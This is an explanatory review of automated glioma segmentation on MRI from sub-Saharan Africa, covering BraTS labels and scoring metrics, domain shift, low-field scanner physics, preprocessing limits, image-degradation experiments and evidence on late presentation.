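# Glioma segmentation on MRI from sub-Saharan Africa: scanner quality, late presentation and how well models transfer

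## Glioma segmentation on MRI and what domain shift means

Gliomas are tumours that grow from glia, the brain's supporting cells. They are the most common malignant tumours of the central nervous system, and median survival with glioblastoma, the most aggressive form, is around 15 months even after surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy. Glioma segmentation means marking which points of the brain the tumour occupies on a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. Since 2012 the usual test of computer models for this task has been the Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge (BraTS), a yearly competition with shared scans and expert outlines. Most of its glioma scans come from hospitals in high-income countries. In *The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge 2023*, Adewole, Rudie and colleagues (2023) introduced a task built on scans from Nigerian centres. They thought it unclear whether the best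 existing methods would work in sub-Saharan Africa, where lower-quality scanners are common and patients are often diagnosed late.

### What the scans show and why doctors want an outline

An MRI examination for a suspected glioma consists of several sequences, which are scans taken with different settings that make different tissues bright. *Advancing Precision*, a review of the BraTS datasets by Bonato, Nanni and Bertoldo (2025), describes what each of the four standard sequences contributes. T1-weighted images show the anatomy of the brain. For contrast-enhanced T1 images, staff first inject a gadolinium agent, which leaks out of blood vessels where the tumour has damaged the blood–brain barrier and makes active tumour appear bright. T2-weighted images make fluid bright, which reveals the swelling (oedema) around a tumour, but cerebrospinal fluid is bright on them too. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated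 inversion recovery) suppresses the cerebrospinal fluid signal, so the oedema and the infiltrating edge of the tumour are easier to see.

A radiologist needs to see the sequences side by side. For example, blood inside a tumour can be bright on T1 even without contrast, so distinguishing it from true enhancement requires comparing the T1 scans from before and after contrast injection.

Surgeons use the outline to plan an operation, radiotherapists use it to plan where the dose should go, and doctors who follow a patient use it to judge whether the tumour is growing. The outline must be three-dimensional because a tumour is irregular in shape and its volume matters. Adewole and colleagues list volume among the factors that bear on survival. Drawing the outline by hand is slow. After the standard BraTS processing, each patient has four sequences, and each sequence is a block of 240 × 240 ×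 155 points, or almost nine million. Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues (2021), in *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification*, call manual tracing tedious, subjective and impractical for large numbers of patients.

### Labels and scored regions

Before annotation, the BraTS organisers align the four volumes to a common brain atlas, resample them to 1 mm cubes (voxels) and remove the skull. Annotators give each voxel one label. In the numbering used since 2023, label 1 is the part of the tumour core that does not enhance, much of it dead tissue; label 2 is the surrounding oedema and invaded tissue; label 3 is enhancing tumour; and 0 is everything else. Older data uses label 4 for enhancing tumour, a common source of error when editions are mixed.

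The competition scores three overlapping regions built from those labels.

| Region | Labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour (ET) | 3 | Tissue that brightens on contrast-enhanced T1, without the blood vessels |
| Tumour core (TC) | 1 and 3 | The bulk that a surgeon would normally remove |
| Whole tumour (WT) | 1, 2 and 3 | The core plus the abnormal bright signal around it on T2 and FLAIR |

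"Whole tumour" is a slightly misleading name. Part of the region is swelling, and no outline drawn from a scan includes every tumour cell, because gliomas also spread into tissue that looks normal on MRI. Baid and colleagues caution that the regions are "image-based and do not reflect strict biologic entities". In low-grade gliomas the core may not enhance at all, which leaves ET empty and greatly affects the scores.

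### How a network turns four volumes into labels

Most current models descend from the U-Net, a neural network with a contracting arm and an expanding arm. The contracting arm runs small filters over the scan and lowers its resolution in steps, so deeper layers cover more of the brain in coarser detail. The expanding arm restores the resolution, and direct links between the arms carry the fine detail across. Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019) kept this design and automated the decisions around it in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*. Their software, nnU-Net ("no new net"), records the image sizes, voxel spacing and class proportions of a training set, then applies fixed rules to choose the preprocessing, the depth of the network and the size of the block of the scan it processes at a time.

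Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues (2026) ran a recent version of nnU-Net on brain tumours in *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026*. The software rescales the brightness of each sequence to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, stacks the four volumes as input channels and cuts them into blocks of 128 × 160 × 112 voxels. For each voxel, the network returns separate probabilities for WT, TC and ET. Kirscher and colleagues averaged these probabilities over five networks and over mirrored copies of each scan, then converted the overlapping regions into a single label per voxel.

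nnU-Net takes its settings from the training data, so a model used at new hospitals keeps the settings chosen for the original ones. Kirscher and colleagues cite earlier work on CT scans of children, where settings derived from adult scans did worse, particularly on small structures.

### Four ways to score an outline

Let P be the set of voxels that a model assigns to a region and G the set in the reference outline. The Dice score measures their overlap:

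Dice = 2 |P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

HD95, the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, measures how far apart the two boundaries are. Write S_P and S_G for the surfaces of the two sets and d(p, S_G) for the distance in millimetres from a point p to the nearest point of S_G. Then

HD95 = max { 95th percentile of d(p, S_G) over p in S_P ; 95th percentile of d(g, S_P) over g in S_G }

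Taking the 95th percentile, and not the maximum, keeps a few stray voxels from deciding the result. Lower is better.

Normalised surface Dice (NSD, also "normalised surface distance") is the share of both surfaces that lies within a tolerance τ of the other:

NSD = ( |{p in S_P : d(p, S_G) ≤ τ}| + |{g in S_G : d(g, S_P) ≤ τ}| ) / ( |S_P| + |S_G| )

The tolerance allows for small imprecisions in the annotator's outlines. The score depends heavily on it, so an NSD reported without its tolerance is close to meaningless. *Training Beyond Convergence* (2026) reports results for one nnU-Net on 35 African validation cases, where the NSD of the three regions was between 0.78 and 0.85 at a tolerance of 1 mm and between 0.51 and 0.59 at 0.5 mm.

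Lesion-wise Dice scores each separate lesion and then averages:

Lesion-wise Dice = (sum of the Dice scores of the L reference lesions) / (TP + FN + FP)

Here TP is the number of reference lesions the model detected, FN the number it missed (so TP + FN = L), and FP the number of predicted lesions that match no reference lesion. A missed lesion adds 0 to the sum, and a false positive enlarges the denominator. BraTS adopted the measure in 2023 because the largest lesion dominates a score computed over the whole scan.

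A patient might have two enhancing lesions 40 mm apart, one of 10,000 voxels (10 mL) and one of 500. A model marks 10,000 voxels at the large lesion, 9,000 of them correctly, and misses the small one. Dice over the whole scan is 2 × 9,000 / (10,000 + 10,500) = 0.88, which looks respectable, but averaging Dice over the two lesions gives (0.90 + 0) / 2 = 0.45.

To compute the boundary scores, suppose the large lesion has a surface of 2,250 voxels in both outlines, the missed small lesion has a surface of 300, and 1,500 surface voxels in each outline lie within 1 mm of the other outline. NSD at 1 mm is then 3,000 / 4,800 = 0.63. The missed lesion makes up about 12% of the reference surface, more than the 5% that HD95 excludes, so HD95 over the whole scan is roughly the distance between the lesions, about 45 mm, even if the outline of the large lesion is off by only 2 mm.

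What counts as a lesion depends on the scoring settings. The 2023 BraTS rules, written by Saluja, Rudie and Baid, first enlarge the reference outline by 3 mm in the adult glioma and African tasks, so that a fragment beside the main tumour does not count as a separate lesion, and they skip reference lesions under 50 voxels. A false lesion of any size still lowers the score, so a single stray speck next to a perfectly outlined tumour halves it. LaBella, Baid and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the BraTS 2023 Intracranial Meningioma Segmentation Challenge*, found many cases clustered near 0.5 because one lesion was outlined very well and another was missed or invented. For 2024 the BraTS organisers began enlarging the predictions too, to reduce the penalty for small false positives, so lesion-wise scores from the two years are not strictly comparable. Papers on African data often report both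 lesion-wise and whole-scan scores, and *Brain Tumor Segmentation in Sub-Sahara Africa with Advanced Transformer and ConvNet Methods* (2025) labels the whole-scan score "legacy".

### The penalty for a missed region

HD95 is undefined when one of the two outlines is empty, because there is no surface to measure to. In that case BraTS assigns the worst possible scores, a Dice of 0 and an HD95 equal to the diagonal of the image. For a volume of 240 × 240 × 155 mm, the diagonal is √(240² + 240² + 155²) = 373.13 mm, which is rounded up to 374 in the 2023 lesion-wise rules. In the example above, the lesion-wise HD95 is (2 + 374) / 2 = 188 mm, even though every boundary the model drew is accurate to within a few millimetres.

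The rule also works in the other direction. If the reference contains no enhancing tumour, a prediction with even one voxel of it scores a Dice of 0 and a distance of 373.13 mm, while an empty prediction scores 1 and 0 mm. Isensee, Jäger and colleagues (2020), in *nnU-Net for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, describe how this affected the results of their winning BraTS 2020 entry. Their variants had mean enhancing tumour distances of 26 to 41 mm on the validation set, yet for their final submission nine cases in ten were at or below about 11 mm. They called the mean "mostly uninformative". They also used the rule to improve their ranking by deleting enhancing tumour wherever the predicted volume fell below a threshold, which removed some true tumour.

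The winning entry in LaBella and colleagues' meningioma challenge had a median lesion-wise HD95 of 0.96 mm for enhancing tumour and a mean of 23.9 mm. By this measure, a typical outline was less than a millimetre off, and a minority of complete failures raised the mean.

A penalised case shifts the average more in a small test set. One such case adds 1.7 mm to the mean distance among the 219 validation cases of BraTS 2021, but 10.7 mm among 35 African validation cases, where it can also lower the mean Dice by 0.03. Two models that differ on a single patient can therefore have very different averages. *SegGuidedNet* (2026) replaces the BraTS penalty with the largest finite distance found in its test set, so the same failure adds less to the mean, and its averages should not be compared directly with those from the challenge.

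### Domain shift

Call the four-channel scan x and the map of labels y. A training set is a sample from some joint distribution p_source(x, y), and the hospital where doctors want to use the model supplies cases from another, p_target(x, y). Domain shift means that the two distributions differ. To see where a difference can come from, add t for the tumour actually present in the patient's head. Annotators work from the scan, so

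p(x, y) = p(y | x) × Σ_t p(x | t) p(t)

and each factor can change by itself.

A change in p(x | t) is an acquisition shift. Scanning the same patient on two scanners produces two different images, one perhaps noisier or with thicker slices. Some of the resulting segmentation errors can be fixed, since a network trained only on sharp scans may not have learned what a blurred edge looks like, but no model or radiologist can recover detail that the scanner never recorded. BraTS processing makes this shift easy to overlook because it resamples every scan to the same 1 mm grid, whatever its original slice thickness.

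A change in p(t) is a shift in case mix, the kinds of tumours that appear in the data. The target hospital may use the same scanner and outlining rules but see more large, diffuse or unusual tumours. The average score then changes even if the model segments each individual tumour as well as before. It can rise, because Dice tends to be higher for large tumours than for small ones.

A change in p(y | x) is an annotation shift, in which two groups of radiologists draw different outlines on the same image, so a lower score need not mean a worse outline. Baid and colleagues acknowledge that other criteria "could be set, resulting in slightly different tumor sub-regions". For example, their protocol counts faint enhancement as ET, and a team that left it out would draw smaller ET regions on the same scans. BraTS has also changed its definition of label 1, from the necrotic core in 2021 to one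 that also includes cysts, calcification and blood in the 2023 African task.

Scans from sub-Saharan Africa may involve shifts in acquisition, case mix and annotation all at once. Adewole and colleagues describe an acquisition shift, with poor contrast and resolution. They also describe a shift in case mix, with presentation at advanced stages and a suspected higher rate of gliomatosis cerebri, a pattern in which the tumour spreads diffusely through large parts of the brain. Tang, Pitarch-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) add in *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* that the African patients in the same data were diagnosed from imaging, while the other glioma patients were diagnosed from tissue. A few of the African cases could therefore be something other than glioma, which would also change the case mix. The annotation shift is probably the smallest of the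 three, since local radiologists corrected the outlines under the common BraTS protocol and a BraTS neuroradiologist approved them, but there is no reason to assume it is zero.

A single drop in Dice is not enough to identify which factor caused it. Kirscher and colleagues trained a network on adult glioma, meningioma and brain metastases and measured a mean Dice of 0.906 on held-out cases of the same kinds. The same network scored 0.831 on the official validation set, which added African gliomas and children's tumours. They do not attribute the 0.075 drop to domain shift, because the two scores come from different scoring software and different mixtures of cases, and because the organisers hide which validation patient belongs to which population.

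Separating the effects of acquisition, case mix and annotation requires comparisons that vary one factor and hold the others constant. Degrading a good scan by computer simulates a poorer acquisition without changing the patient or the reference outline. Comparing patients with tumours of similar volume removes much of the difference in case mix. Asking two groups of radiologists to outline the same scans measures annotation shift directly.

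## How lower-field scanners and thick slices change the image

Sub-Saharan Africa has few MRI scanners, and many of them have weak magnets. Most hospitals in high-income countries use scanners with a field strength of 1.5 or 3 tesla (T). "Low-field" can mean anything from under 0.1 T to about 1 T, so the term is imprecise unless the field strength is given.

### Scanners in the region

Ogbole, Adeyomoye and colleagues (2018), in *Survey of magnetic resonance imaging availability in West Africa*, counted MRI scanners between September 2015 and September 2016. They found 84 for 372 million people, or 0.23 per million, compared with about 52 per million in Japan. Nigeria had 58 of them, mostly permanent magnets below 0.3 T (45 according to the survey's text, 47 according to its table). The other Nigerian scanners ran at 1.5 T. No country in the region had a 3 T scanner.

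*A framework for advancing sustainable magnetic resonance imaging access in Africa* presents a 2020 survey of 157 clinicians and scientists across sub-Saharan Africa by the Consortium for Advancement of MRI Education and Research in Africa. In the survey, the average was still below one scanner per million people. About 39% of the scanners were low-field systems, most of them obsolete but still in daily use.

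Piersson, Nunoo and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of advanced brain MRI techniques for clinical and research purposes*, found 16 MRI scanners in Ghana in 2024, three of them out of service. Of the 13 working scanners, 12 ran at 1.5 T and one at 3 T. Eleven of the 13 sites also used 3D T1 sequences in clinical work, which normally give slices of about 1 mm. African scans are therefore not all low-field or thick-sliced, and the BraTS-Africa scans come from 1.5 T machines. But Ghana has more scanners per head than most of its neighbours, and ten of the 13 working scanners were in the region around the capital. *Case-based review of low-field MRI in resource-constrained settings* cites a 2025 count by the International Atomic Energy Agency of about 126 MRI units across all low-income countries, against 32,814 in high-income countries.

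Cost affects which images a patient gets. In Ghana a brain scan cost 1,806 cedis on average with gadolinium contrast agent and 1,156 without, so the agent added more than half to the price. Martin Gathogo, a radiologist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, told a conference in May 2026 that a scan in Kenya costs $80 to $120 while the median monthly income is $180, according to *ISMRM*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Many patients pay out of pocket. Those who forgo the contrast agent have no contrast-enhanced T1 image, which radiologists and models need to outline enhancing tumour.

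Maintenance and staffing affect the images too. Gathogo described missing spare parts and skilled staff leaving for richer countries, and counted 248 registered radiologists for 53.3 million Kenyans. Ogbole and colleagues attribute the popularity of permanent magnets partly to unstable electricity, because high-field magnets need cryogens and a dependable power supply. But temperature, humidity and electromagnetic interference can degrade images from low-field machines, and permanent magnets are especially vulnerable, according to *Repeatability of image quality in very low field MRI* (2023).

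Gulani, Kandasamy and colleagues (2025) warn in *Expanding Access to MRI* that scanners past their serviceable life can end up in "equipment graveyards" in the countries that receive them, so buying old high-field machines is not an easy solution. They estimate that a new 1.5 T scanner costs more than $1 million to buy and a mid-field machine (0.1 to 1 T) costs $300,000 to $700,000. Some of their team installed a new 0.55 T scanner in rural India, where two radiographers with no MRI experience ran it with automated assistance after one week of training. Radiologists rated the image quality "good" in 407 of 413 patients. The ratings covered general diagnostic use and did not test tumour outlines, but they are a reason not to treat a new 0.55 T system as equivalent to a 0.3 T magnet that has outlived its service contract.

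### How field strength, voxel size and scan time set the noise

In a magnetic field, slightly more of the body's hydrogen nuclei line up with the field than against it, and the scanner detects this small surplus. The surplus grows in proportion to the field strength B. The nuclei also rotate at a frequency proportional to B, and a faster rotation induces a larger voltage in the receiver coil, so the signal grows as B². At ordinary clinical field strengths most of the noise comes from the patient's body and grows as B. Dividing one by the other gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) that rises about linearly with field:

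SNR ∝ B × Δx × Δy × Δz × √T

Here Δx, Δy and Δz are the side lengths of a voxel, where Δz is the slice thickness, and T is the time the scanner spends collecting signal for that voxel. A larger voxel gives more signal because it holds more nuclei. A longer scan averages out noise, but the signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of T.

Thicker slices can make up for the signal-to-noise ratio lost at low field without a longer scan, but they reduce resolution through the slices. At the same in-plane resolution, slice thickness and scan time, a 0.3 T scan has 0.2 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a 1.5 T scan. Increasing the slice thickness from 1 mm to 5 mm multiplies the ratio by 5, so the low-field image has the same signal-to-noise ratio as a 1.5 T image with 1 mm slices but one fifth of the resolution through the slices. Keeping 1 mm slices at 0.3 T and making up the difference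 with scan time alone would take 25 times as long, so a four-minute sequence would take 100 minutes.

The linear rule fails at both ends of the range. As the field drops, noise from the patient shrinks until noise from the coil's electrical resistance dominates. Coil noise grows as about the fourth root of B, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls as B to the power 7/4. At 0.3 T the ratio would then be 0.06 times that at 1.5 T instead of 0.2 times, and 5 mm slices would bring it up to only 30% of the 1.5 T value. Both noise sources matter for a head coil at a few tenths of a tesla, so the true figure lies between 30% and the 100% that the linear rule gives. At the upper end, the longer recovery times of tissue at 3 T reduce the expected gain.

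A weaker magnet also allows a slower readout. Fat and water differ in frequency by about 220 Hz at 1.5 T but only about 45 Hz at 0.3 T, so the scanner can read out the signal about five times more slowly before fat shifts visibly out of place. This can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by up to √5, or 2.2 times. However, a slow readout needs a uniform magnetic field, which an ageing permanent magnet may not provide. The comparison also assumes equal collection time per voxel, whereas the 3D sequences that usually produce 1 mm slices collect signal from the whole volume at every pulse. The linear rule is probably a fair guess for a modern mid-field scanner and an overestimate for an old one.

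### Weaker enhancement and a blurred rim

Two images with the same signal-to-noise ratio can still differ in how clearly they show a tumour. T1 is the time constant with which tissue regains its magnetisation after a radio pulse, and it shortens at lower field: grey matter has a T1 of about 1.0 second at 1.5 T and a little over half that at 0.3 T. Gadolinium makes tumour bright by shortening T1 further. If T1₀ is the value before injection, C the concentration of the agent and r its relaxivity (how strongly it acts), then

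1/T1 = 1/T1₀ + r × C

and the brightness of a simple T1-weighted image is roughly proportional to 1 − exp(−TR/T1), where TR is the time between pulses.

Suppose a tumour has a T1 before contrast of 1.4 seconds at 1.5 T and 0.76 seconds at 0.3 T, with a gadolinium relaxivity of 4 per second per mmol/L, a concentration of 0.5 mmol/L and a repetition time (TR) of 0.5 seconds. At 1.5 T the injection raises the tumour's brightness from 0.30 to 0.74, a factor of 2.5. At 0.3 T it raises the brightness from 0.48 to 0.81, a factor of only 1.7, because the tissue already recovers quickly without the agent. Shortening TR to 0.25 seconds brings the factor back to 2.0 but reduces the signal from the enhanced tumour by 30%. Gadolinium agents act slightly more strongly at low field, which makes up a little of the loss. T2, which makes oedema bright on T2 and FLAIR images, changes much less with field, so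 on physical grounds the outer edge of the whole tumour should be affected less than the enhancing part.

Thick slices then dilute whatever enhancement there is, because each voxel records the average of everything inside it (the partial-volume effect). Glioblastomas typically show an enhancing rim around a dead centre, and the amount of dilution depends on the angle at which the slice cuts the rim. Where a rim 2 mm thick runs along the top of the tumour, parallel to the slices, it fills only 40% of a 5 mm voxel, so its contrast with its surroundings is at most 40% of what it would be in a 1 mm slice. Where the rim stands upright at the sides, it passes through the full depth of the slice and stays sharp. For a spherical tumour with a radius of 20 mm, the radius of the outline changes by less than 0.2 mm within a 5 mm slice through the middle. In the topmost 5 mm slice it shrinks from 13.2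 mm to zero, so no single outline can be correct for the full depth of that slice.

Vogl, Ruff and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real patients. In *Quantification of the Impact of Slice Thickness on Volumetric Analysis*, they measured 46 untreated glioblastomas on contrast-enhanced T1 images at three slice thicknesses, using semi-automatic software whose outlines they corrected by hand.

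| Slice thickness | Mean volume | Mean excess over 1 mm slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 36.4 cm³ | reference |
| 3 mm | 38.6 cm³ | 7% |
| 4–5 mm | 41.0 cm³ | 16% |

Smaller tumours had larger percentage errors, as expected from their greater surface area relative to volume, and the worst case was 41% too large. For the thickest slices, the average overestimate was 19% on 1.5 T scanners and 10% on 3 T scanners. The 3 mm images were reconstructed from the 1 mm scan, so their 7% overestimate reflects slice thickness alone. The 4–5 mm images came from a different type of sequence, which may account for some of their 16% overestimate.

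An outline that contains the whole true tumour but is 16% too large has a Dice score of 2 / 2.16 = 0.93, so slice thickness alone could lower a good model's score by about 0.07. A benchmark may not show this loss if annotators draw the reference on the same thick-slice images, because the reference will also be too large. A model trained on thin slices could then score lower for drawing a tighter outline that is closer to the real tumour.

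### What the BraTS preprocessing can and cannot repair

The BraTS pipeline, which Adewole and colleagues applied to the African scans unchanged, first converts the scanner's DICOM files to the simpler NIfTI format. To protect patients, the conversion discards the header, which contains their details but also technical entries such as the field strength. Unless the organisers publish those entries separately, a researcher cannot sort the converted files by scanner. Some scans never reach this step. For *FAIR African brain data*, Wogu, Ogoh and colleagues (2025) collected brain scans from three Nigerian centres, two with 1.5 T machines and one with a 0.3 T machine, and found many of them saved as JPEGs or in other formats that analysis software could not use. Centres had also deleted images for lack of storage.

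Next, the software aligns the four sequences with one another and with SRI24, a template made from the scans of 24 healthy adults. The alignment is rigid, so it can shift and rotate the brain but not stretch it. Slices 5 mm thick provide few samples in one direction, so the software can easily misalign the scans by a millimetre or two. Such an error is hard to see, but it matters for a rim 2 mm thick. Annotators of the African scans also had an image made by subtracting the pre-contrast T1 scan from the post-contrast one. If the two scans are misaligned, the subtraction produces bright edges at the border between tissues, and these look like enhancement.

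During registration the software also resamples every scan to 1 mm cubes. The template is 155 mm tall, so a scan with 5 mm slices and no gaps supplies 31 measured slices, and the other 124 are weighted averages of their neighbours. For a point a fraction w of the way from slice k to slice k + 1, linear interpolation gives

I = (1 − w) × I_k + w × I_(k+1)

The resampled scan has the dimensions of a 1 mm scan but no more information than the original. If averaging over 5 mm has faded a small lesion, the lesion stays faded, and the scanner never measured the tissue in any gaps between slices. Seen from the side, the tumour often has a staircase edge or a smooth taper that does not exist in the patient. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists on segmentation, advises against resampling thick slices to thinner ones because "interpolation may introduce fictitious information". Adewole and colleagues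 note that the poor resolution of their example scan is clearest in the side view.

The last step removes the skull and scalp with a neural network, which can also cut away tumour that touches the skull or leave bright fat behind. Leftover fat affects the whole image because nnU-Net rescales each sequence by the mean and standard deviation inside the brain mask. If 2% of the voxels in the mask are fat five standard deviations above the brain average, the measured standard deviation rises by about 22%, and every difference between tissues in the rescaled image shrinks by 18%.

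Wogu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a field test of standard software on such scans. None of the face-removal tools they tried worked on the Nigerian images, so they removed patients' faces by hand. Advanced software for separating brain tissues also failed, as did SynthSR, an AI tool that turns clinical scans into high-resolution ones. These failures are a reason to check each step of the BraTS pipeline on African scans, but they do not show that the pipeline fails on them, because the study did not test the BraTS skull-stripping network or registration to SRI24.

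### Experiments that degrade scans on purpose

Two studies from 2026 damaged clean images by computer and measured the effect on Dice.

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained nnU-Net on BraTS scans and tested it on 271 held-out cases with fixed reference outlines. They added random noise, blur, uneven shading across the image (a bias field) and changes in contrast, each at increasing strengths. Dice averaged over the three tumour regions fell only slightly, from 0.900 on clean scans to 0.882 under the strongest shading, the most harmful of the four changes. Blur also lowered the score, while noise and contrast changes made almost no difference.

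Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, trained two small 2D networks on computer-generated brains with tumours and applied eight kinds of image damage at five strengths to 400 test slices from 10 simulated patients. The better network's whole-tumour Dice fell from 0.990 on clean images to 0.089 under the heaviest noise. At medium strength, a contrast change did the most harm, cutting that network's score by 76%.

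Much of the disagreement comes from how strongly each study corrupted its images. Shet and colleagues' strongest noise had a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the brain's intensities. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal went up to 1.4 on images rescaled to a standard deviation of one, and Dice was still 0.986 at their second-lowest strength. Their contrast changes were also much more extreme. Differences in training matter too, because nnU-Net randomly varies noise, blur and contrast in its training scans and so had already been trained on similar damage. Its standard training does not include uneven shading, the corruption that hurt it most. The small networks were trained only on flipped and rotated images. Their simulated brains were also far easier to segment than real ones, as the Dice of 0.990 on uncorrupted images suggests, so the drop in their scores is a poor guide to how much a clinical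 model would lose.

If a 1.5 T scan has a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 and brain intensities that vary by about a quarter of their mean, moving to 0.3 T with the same small voxels lowers the ratio to 8 under the linear rule. Noise is then half a standard deviation of the brain's intensities, two and a half times Shet and colleagues' maximum. Using 5 mm slices instead returns the noise to its original level but blurs the image. Slice thickness is therefore likely to matter more than noise in scans from weak magnets, but neither experiment varied it. Shet and colleagues' strongest blur had a standard deviation of 1 mm in every direction, whereas averaging over a 5 mm slice produces a blur with a standard deviation of about 1.4 mm in one direction and leaves only one measurement every 5 mm.

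Mielcarz, Klaaby and Ghazi (2026) used African scans in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, applying seven simulated artefacts at five settings to 95 BraTS-Africa cases. They mainly studied how five large pretrained networks represent the damaged images, but also checked how consistent a separate segmentation model's outlines remained. Ghosting, in which faint copies of the head appear across the image, and Rician noise, the kind that MRI produces when the signal is weak, reduced consistency most. The noise was probably several times stronger than Shet and colleagues', since its strength was 7% to 15% of the image's full intensity range and the brain usually occupies only part of that range. Mielcarz and colleagues chose the settings by eye, so none corresponds to a particular scanner.

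Low-field scans take longer, giving patients more time to move, which can cause ghosting. *Degradation-Aware Blur-Segmentation of Brain Tumor* (2026) simulates motion in all four sequences of the 369 labelled BraTS 2020 cases and trains a network on the resulting images.

A model's confidence does not necessarily fall when a scan is damaged. Under the strongest shading, the uncertainty that Shet and colleagues' single network assigned to its outlines rose by only about 5%, while the mismatch between its confidence and accuracy grew by about 25%. Disagreement among three networks trained from different random starting points rose by 23% under shading and 31% under blur, so a hospital that ran several networks would have a better chance of noticing a bad scan.

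Simulations cannot replace real low-field images, which combine noise, blur, weaker enhancement and geometric distortion. *MR imaging in the low-field* (2025) reviews low-field segmentation studies, but they cover targets other than glioma, such as fetal organs, knee cartilage and lung cysts. The argument that brain tumour segmentation is much less accurate at 0.3 T still rests mostly on physics.

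### Which tumour regions are most exposed

Enhancing tumour is the most vulnerable region because it is often thin, so thick slices average its signal with that of nearby tissue, and because it depends on a single sequence whose contrast weakens at low field. Small separate lesions are also vulnerable. A lesion 6 mm across, centred on the boundary between two 5 mm slices, fills at most 60% of the depth of either slice, and if the model misses it, its lesion-wise Dice score is zero. The tumour core is bulkier, but the enhancing rim usually marks its outer border, so if the rim fades at the top and bottom of the tumour, the model can miss part of the core too. The whole tumour is the largest region and is visible on two sequences that depend less on field strength, but it is more exposed to uneven shading, because a smooth change in brightness can resemble oedema or hide it.

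Shet and colleagues' results on the official BraTS-GoAT validation set fit this ordering. Dice was lower than on their internal test by 0.050 for the whole tumour, 0.095 for the core and 0.087 for enhancing tumour, and many of the misses were small satellite lesions. Those validation cases also differ in tumour type and population, so image quality may explain only part of the gap.

In *On the Role of MRI Sequences in Cross-Dataset Generalization*, Grande, Pitol and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on each MRI sequence, using either BraTS 2020 or BraTS 2024 scans, and tested it on the other dataset. They conclude that FLAIR transfers best and T1-based sequences worst. Their results support this for networks trained on the 2024 data and tested on the 2020 scans, where FLAIR scored 76.2% and contrast-enhanced T1 scored 65.3%. In the other direction, T2 did best at 62.3%, and FLAIR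 fell to 58.2%, about 20 points below a FLAIR network trained on the 2024 data. The 2020 scans show patients before surgery and the 2024 scans show them after treatment, so the experiment is weak evidence about scanner quality. The networks also outlined the tumour as a single region, which favours FLAIR and T2.

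## How late presentation changes the tumours in the scans

Adewole and colleagues considered late presentation a more important obstacle for existing models than weak scanners, and wrote that African patients tend to arrive "at advanced stages". Strictly speaking, gliomas have no stages, because staging describes how far a cancer has spread to lymph nodes and other organs, and gliomas almost never leave the brain and spinal cord. Pathologists instead grade them from 1 to 4 by how the tissue looks under a microscope and, more recently, by its genetic changes. Most glioblastomas are grade 4 from the start, however early the patient sees a doctor, so "advanced stages" can only mean that the patient waited a long time and the tumour is large. Delay can also raise the grade of a slow tumour, because some lower-grade gliomas turn into high-grade ones.

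The effect of a delay depends on how fast the tumour grows. If a glioblastoma doubles in volume every 50 days, a three-month delay multiplies its volume by about 3.5 and its diameter by about 1.5. Growth rates vary a lot between patients and fall as tumours get larger, so these figures are only rough.

### Delay, size and condition in hospital series

Adewole and colleagues cite glioma death rates that rose by about 25% in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2016 while falling by 10% to 30% in the Global North, and they list delayed presentation as one of several possible causes. These figures are weak evidence of delay because better detection would also raise the number of recorded deaths. According to *Management of glioblastoma*, a perspective from Nigeria, patients there "usually present late, with significant tumor burden", but this is expert opinion. The measurements come from small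 series of patients at a few hospitals.

*Retrospective Evaluation of MRI Pattern of Glioblastoma in a Tertiary Hospital* (Ogbole, Ogunleye and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 glioblastomas scanned on a 0.2 T machine in Ibadan, Nigeria. Their volumes ranged from 16.5 to 262 mL, with a mean of 89 mL. *Clinicopathologic Features and Early Surgical Outcome of Astrocytomas in Eldoret, Kenya* reports a mean of 110 mL for high-grade tumours. *Pattern of care and treatment outcome of high-grade glioma patients* (Gechu, Tekelemariam and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 80 mL at four Ethiopian teaching hospitals. In Enugu, Nigeria, only four patients with high-grade glioma had a tumour of 50 mL or less, according to *The Challenges of Management of High-grade Gliomas in Nigeria* (Ndubuisi, Mezue and colleagues, 2017).

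The 46 untreated glioblastomas that Vogl and colleagues measured on 1 mm slices had a mean volume of 36 mL. Thick slices increased the measured volume by 16%, far too little to explain a two- to threefold difference. But the methods differ. Gechu and colleagues multiplied length, width and height and divided by two, which they say may overestimate irregular tumours. Ogbole and colleagues do not state how they measured volume. Half of their tumours contained cysts, one of them 176 mL, so the measured volume can depend heavily on whether cysts count as tumour.

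The evidence on delay is less consistent. In *Profile and Outcome of Management of Brain Tumours in Kaduna Northwestern Nigeria*, by Danjuma, Dauda and colleagues, the nine glioma patients reached a neurosurgeon after about five weeks, compared with 70 weeks for patients with meningiomas, which grow slowly. In Zimbabwe, most glioma patients saw a neurosurgeon within a month of their first symptoms, according to *Landscape, presentation, and characteristics of brain gliomas in Zimbabwe* (Jokonya, Musara and colleagues, 2021). The table also uses the Karnofsky score, which rates how well a patient functions from 0 to 100. Patients can care for themselves at 70 or above and need considerable help at 50.

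| Place | Patients | Time with symptoms | Tumour volume | Karnofsky score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibadan, Nigeria | 14 glioblastomas | not given | mean 89 mL | not given |
| Enugu, Nigeria | about 32 high-grade gliomas | mean 3.1 months | above 50 mL in all but four | 70 or more in 19% |
| Kaduna, Nigeria | 9 gliomas | mean 5 weeks | not given | mean 40 |
| Eldoret, Kenya | 22 high-grade astrocytomas | mean 106 days | mean 110 mL | median 50 |
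| Ethiopia | 40 high-grade gliomas | median 3 months | mean 80 mL | 70 or more in 90% |
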